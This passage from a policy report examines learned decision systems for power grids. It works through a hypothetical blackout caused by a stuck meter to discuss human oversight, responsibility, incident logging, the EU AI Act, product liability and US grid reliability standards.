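Designers can make it harder to approve a proposal without thinking. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* says an interface can help people learn by explaining the system's advice, letting them explore alternatives, requiring them to contribute, or showing them patterns in their own behaviour. A grid tool could, for instance, have dispatchers choose a plan before it displays its own. It could also show a dispatcher that she approved her last 200 proposals in under five seconds each. Both ideas take time, so they suit day-ahead planning better than an overload that dispatchers must respond to within minutes.

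Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, notes that information in GridOptions still flows only from the tool to the dispatcher, and examines interfaces that adapt to how urgent a decision is. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, limit automation to supporting tasks. Their display shows what the automation is doing, what it proposes and who is in charge of each task, with brief reasons. They held workshops with expert controllers to determine when control should be transferred and how much explanation is useful. Workshops can identify what controllers would accept, but a separate test is needed to establish whether the display helps them catch errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations do not guarantee understanding, and that productivity targets can reward staff for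 accepting advice quickly.

Training addresses the loss of practice more directly. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that controllers constantly judge how far they can trust colleagues, institutions and tools. It recommends protecting controllers' expertise and teaching them what an agent does well and badly. Dispatchers could also run the grid by hand on some shifts when load is low, and practise difficult cases in a simulator.

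Such a simulator could also run the test that the GridOptions study left out. On some days, the tool would propose a plan based on an outdated line limit, without warning the dispatcher. The operator could count how many dispatchers reject the plan and measure how long they take.

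## Responsibility, records and law

Suppose two power lines, A and B, carry electricity into a city, each with a limit of 100 megawatts. A carries 96 megawatts and B carries 85, but B's meter has been stuck at 60 for 40 minutes. Because A is above 95% of its limit, a learned policy proposes a topology action that would move 30 megawatts from A to B. A shield simulates the action using the same meter readings, predicts loads of 66 megawatts on A and 90 on B, and allows it. The dispatcher sees only these predictions and approves the action within a minute. B's load rises to 115 megawatts, the line sags into a tree, and a relay disconnects it. All 181 megawatts then move to A, whose relay disconnects that line too, and the city loses power for three hours.

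Four parties contributed to this blackout.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the policy | It had trained the policy in a simulator where every reading is correct | Test the policy with stuck meters, or warn the operator that nobody had |
| Supplier of the meter data | Its log showed that the meter had stopped updating, and it had marked the reading as stale | Phone the control room as well |
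| Operator | Its engineers knew that the policy's interface dropped such marks | Repair the interface, or give the policy loads from the state estimator |
| Dispatcher | The two predicted loads | Check B's load on another screen, given more time |

Any of the four could have prevented the blackout, so assigning responsibility also requires comparing what each knew, how long each had to act and what each had the authority to decide. The operator knew about the interface fault, had months to repair it and decided what the dispatcher would see, whereas the dispatcher had about a minute and no sign of trouble. Most of the responsibility therefore seems to lie with the operator. If the screen had shown B's reading as stale, the approval would look careless, and if the developer had advertised the policy as tolerant of bad data, much of the blame would move to the developer.

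### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and control it. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns from experience can fully predict or control it. Society must then give up such machines or accept harm for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

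Matthias's argument does not apply well to the blackout, because the policy did nothing unpredictable. If B had really carried 60 megawatts, the action would have been good, and a conventional optimisation program with the same reading might have proposed it too. The argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning in use. Most of the grid agents in earlier sections have fixed weights after training, so an operator can at least test the exact version that it will run.

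Responsibility is harder to assign when every reading is correct and the policy still makes a terrible choice because of a quirk in its weights. Although nobody could have foreseen that particular choice, the developer and the operator both knew that trained networks can have such quirks, and they chose to connect one to a power grid anyway. Many legal systems similarly hold the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for a bite, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

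Existing duties support this reply. Under the EU's 2017 rules on electricity transmission, the grid operator has to keep flows within security limits and follow the N-1 rule, whatever software it uses. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues more broadly that ordinary practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) are less satisfied. They distinguish several gaps, including one in blame and another that opens when the people in charge cannot explain a decision to those it affects. The operator's duty makes it answerable to the city, but does not guarantee that it can explain a decision.

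Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that a person with little real control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Two of her cases involve misleading measurements. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the command to close, but the valve was stuck open. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to take over an aircraft whose instruments disagreed. Much of the early blame in both cases fell on the people at the controls.

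The dispatcher in the example is in much the same position. It would be true that a human approved the decision, and lawyers for the other parties could use that fact to shift blame away from their clients. Elish's argument suggests that an investigator should establish what the dispatcher could have noticed before asking whether they were careless. Some dispatchers do ignore clear warnings, and the argument does not excuse them.

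A duty on the operator protects the dispatcher only if the operator does not pass the blame down. Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight among several people and assigning each task explicitly. In the example, nobody was responsible for the quality of the measurements. An operator might give that task to an engineer and make the dispatcher responsible for single actions, the developers for trends in the policy's behaviour, and a compliance officer for making sure the other three report to one another.

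### What an investigator needs to replay the decision

To find out what happened, an investigator has to reconstruct the information available to the policy, the shield and the dispatcher at that moment, which requires more than a list of switching commands.

| Record | What it should include | What it would show in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Raw and corrected readings, with their times and quality marks | B's meter had read exactly 60 for 40 minutes |
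| Model version | Weights, settings, list of permitted actions, any random seed | Which policy was running, and whether anyone had retrained it |
| Proposed action | The action and the scores of its main rivals | Whether moving power to B was a clear favourite or a near tie |
| Shield or fallback controller | Its inputs, its forecast, and whether it intervened | The shield predicted 90 megawatts and did not intervene |
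| The person's view | Screen contents, warnings, time taken, response | No sign of stale data, and an approval within a minute |
| Executed action | Switch movements and the loads that followed, from separate equipment | B rose to 115 megawatts |

The proposed and executed actions need separate records because a shield, a dispatcher or a faulty switch may make them differ. The recorders also need synchronised clocks. After the August 2003 blackout, investigators struggled to put events in order because many recorders were not synchronised.

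Storage is cheap, since a grid with 10,000 measurements, recorded every five minutes at four bytes each, produces only about 4 gigabytes of observations a year. Recordings of the dispatcher's screen would take more space and raise questions about workplace surveillance, which an operator should settle with its staff before recording starts.

With these records, the investigator can load the same weights, feed in the same observation and check that the policy produces the same action. If it does not, the records are incomplete. The investigator then changes B's reading from 60 to 85 and runs the policy again. If the policy now leaves B alone, the stuck meter caused the original action. Given the corrected reading, the shield forecasts 115 megawatts and vetoes the action, so its rule was sound and only its input was wrong.

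But if the policy proposes the same action even with the correct reading, repeating the run will show the investigator only that the policy does not respond to B's load as it should. Explanation methods may suggest why, but they have the weaknesses described earlier. The European Commission states on its *AI Act* web page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a particular action, and gives this as a reason for regulation.

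Replay also cannot reconstruct the human causes of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough for work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody properly exercised. In the example, an investigator would need emails, contracts and interviews to learn why the engineers left the interface unrepaired for months, because no log would record the reason.

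### When a routing policy is a "safety component"

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that already needs safety approval, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a learned routing policy is high-risk therefore depends largely on what "safety component" means.

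*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The first test depends on the purpose that the developer declares. A developer could describe the policy in the example as a way to save on redispatch costs, and it would then have no safety function. The second test is harder to avoid because a blackout endangers people, such as those who depend on medical equipment at home. The developer might reply that the dispatcher and the relays are there to stop a bad proposal from causing harm, but in the example the dispatcher approved the action and the relays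 disconnected both lines.

Official guidance on this point is still a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte reports in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the draft came out on 19 May, more than three months late, and that there is no formal timetable for adopting it. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

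The draft defines "safety component" narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, an infrastructure system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and its user is an organisation that a government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same policy could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator and unregulated at a smaller one. The European Commission gives examples to show where the boundary lies, and several are close to routing.

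| Network | AI system | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Roads | Analyses traffic flow but does not trigger changes | No |
| Power | Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Yes |
| Power | Detects anomalies for staff to check | No |
| Power | Warns the control room of a likely outage | No |
| Power | Forecasts demand | No |
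| Internet | Optimises the network or predicts its load | No |

On this reading, a learned traffic-light controller is high-risk, and a traffic-splitting policy such as DOTE probably is not. The classification is much less clear for power grid systems, because two of the examples describe almost the same anomaly detector but only one is classed as high-risk, and none describes a policy that chooses topology actions.

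The nearest is the outage warning, which the Commission excludes because it only adds to the control room's options and because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. A bad topology proposal, however, can cause an outage if the dispatcher approves it. A policy that acts by itself should probably count as a safety component, and a day-ahead planning tool like GridOptions probably should not. The policy in the example lies between them. Exempting it because a person approves each action would depend heavily on that person catching bad proposals, which the evidence on over-reliance in the previous section gives reason to doubt.

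### Why rail follows a different route

Annex III of the EU AI Act mentions road traffic but not railways. Rail comes under the Act through product law, because Section B of Annex I lists the EU's existing directive on the safety and compatibility of railway systems, along with laws on civil aviation and several kinds of vehicle.

Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to Section B products. According to the amending regulation, the sector's own laws will eventually incorporate requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, including those on logs, oversight and robustness. This makes some sense, because railways already have approval bodies that understand interlockings, and a second approval might contradict the first. But the requirements will not exist for trains until someone writes them into railway law. Meanwhile, member states may allow developers to test such systems in real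 conditions, under a plan agreed with the authorities.

A dispatching assistant might not count as high-risk under either route. Since the interlocking already prevents collisions, the developer of a tool like Deutsche Bahn's could reasonably argue that it is not a safety component. The tool could still strand thousands of passengers, but the Act's high-risk rules address danger, and long delays are not usually dangerous.

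### Logs, oversight, robustness and incident reports

If the grid policy in the example were high-risk, the Act would put duties on both its developer (the "provider") and the operator (the "deployer"). An operator that trains its own policy is normally both.

Article 15 covers the stuck meter most directly. It requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to do this. It also covers deliberately manipulated inputs. A developer that had never tested its policy with a stuck meter would struggle to show compliance.

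Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. A screen with only two predicted loads and a button to approve them would be unlikely to meet this standard. Article 26 requires the operator to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

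The rule on logs is vaguer. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The fuller text in activeMind.legal's *Article 12* specifies that these events must be relevant to identifying risks, to monitoring the system after its sale, or to the operator's own monitoring. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance page, lists minimum contents that include the people involved in oversight, but the Act applies that list only to remote biometric identification. The developer of a grid policy has to work out which events are relevant, and could arguably leave out what the dispatcher saw.

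Operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. That may be too short for a large investigation. The final report on the August 2003 blackout came out nearly eight months later. An operator would presumably save its logs after a blackout, but it might not save logs from earlier near misses, which could show that the same fault had occurred before.

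Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the developer must notify the authorities as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and a serious incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that the limit is 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

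The phrase "serious and irreversible" excludes many disruptions. According to Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary of the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance, a disruption is serious if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety. It is irreversible if, for example, someone has to rebuild infrastructure or cannot quickly replace specialised equipment. The three-hour blackout in the example might be serious, but the power came back and nothing needed rebuilding. The developer might not have to report it unless somebody suffered serious harm or there was major damage to property.

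The draft guidance would narrow the duty further. Where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules, such as those for critical infrastructure under the EU's NIS 2 Directive, companies would have to report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. This would spare them from reporting the same event twice. But NIS 2 is a cybersecurity law, and it may not cover a policy that simply made a bad decision. Regulators could then miss the incidents that other operators would learn the most from.

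### Application dates and product liability

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The European Union's July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

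It is unclear how this exemption would apply to a policy that its operator retrains every few months. Retraining keeps the neural network's design the same, but the policy's decisions may change a great deal, and earlier proofs about it may no longer hold. An operator and a regulator could easily disagree about whether retraining is a significant change of design.

A separate EU law on product liability, Directive 2024/2853, takes effect sooner. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume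 a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. Good records could therefore help a developer as well as a claimant.

In the example, a resident whose medical device failed during the blackout might have a claim against the policy's developer. A factory that lost a day's production would not, because the directive covers personal injury and damage to private property or private data, but not purely commercial losses. The operator also could not use the directive to recover the cost of a damaged line, and would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

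The data supplier's position is less certain. The directive can treat a digital service as a component of a product if the product needs the service to work and the manufacturer controls how the two are combined. Here the operator hired the supplier, so the developer probably did not have that control. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs most negligence claims against an operator.

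### Standards, guidance and audits in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act, but it adopted binding reliability standards for its power grid in the years after the 2003 blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and a federal regulator approves them and can impose large fines. They apply to grid companies regardless of what software those companies use.

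Several standards would apply to the example. Transmission operators must act to keep their part of the grid reliable and assess its condition at least every 30 minutes. They need a procedure for handling poor-quality real-time data, and the people who run the grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate. An interface that removed the flags from stale readings might violate the rule on data quality. A regulator could then hold the operator responsible without any law on AI, as critics of the idea of a responsibility gap would expect. However, these standards do not specify how to test a neural network or which model versions to keep.

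NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations. It offers advice and creates no new duties. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other government agencies issued guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. These principles are sensible, but operators do not have to follow them unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

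Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to file a complete inventory of their AI systems within 60 days, along with their policies for managing them. The regulator named brittleness, configuration errors and cyberattacks among its concerns, and plans to compare the utilities' procedures with accepted governance frameworks.

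The order is binding, but so far it requires only disclosure. Its definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would include the demand forecasts and outage warnings that the European draft leaves out of the high-risk category. An inventory could show whether any utility already lets a learned policy choose switching actions, though it would not make the policy safer. Outsiders currently have to guess from research papers and press releases.

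Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) call for much broader action in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They compare the spread of AI with the way utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which exposed them to cyber threats they still struggle to contain. They expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in or return to older methods. Their proposals for governments and companies draw on established practice for bringing risky technology into critical systems. They want these measures in place now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

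These proposals come from a research institute and have no legal force. The institute's claim that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid also goes further than the evidence on learned routing, which only a few operators have begun to approach. But the argument about timing does not depend on that claim. A fallback is much easier to preserve before anyone depends on the new system, because restoring a manual procedure may take years once a learned policy has replaced it and the dispatchers who knew it have retired.

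### Cost and delay

EU legislators have partly accepted the objection that rules of this kind cost money and slow down useful tools. The European Union justified the postponement by saying that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards are meant to show developers how to comply in practice. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. A developer that wanted to comply early would have had to guess what the remaining standards would require.

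A policy that finds better topology actions could save money and might also prevent blackouts that dispatchers could not. A rule that kept such a policy out of service for two years could do more harm than the policy's mistakes. Nobody can yet tell how often this would happen, because none of the published grid agents has run a real grid.

Some duties also cost much more than others. Outside assessments and extensive documentation can be expensive, particularly for a small developer. Keeping a few gigabytes of observations and a copy of each model version costs very little, and an operator would want both after a blackout even if no law required them.

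Postponing the rules lets an operator that installs a policy in November 2027 keep using it under the exemption as long as its design does not change significantly. If regulators count retraining as a significant change, the operator will have a reason to keep the old weights even as the grid changes.
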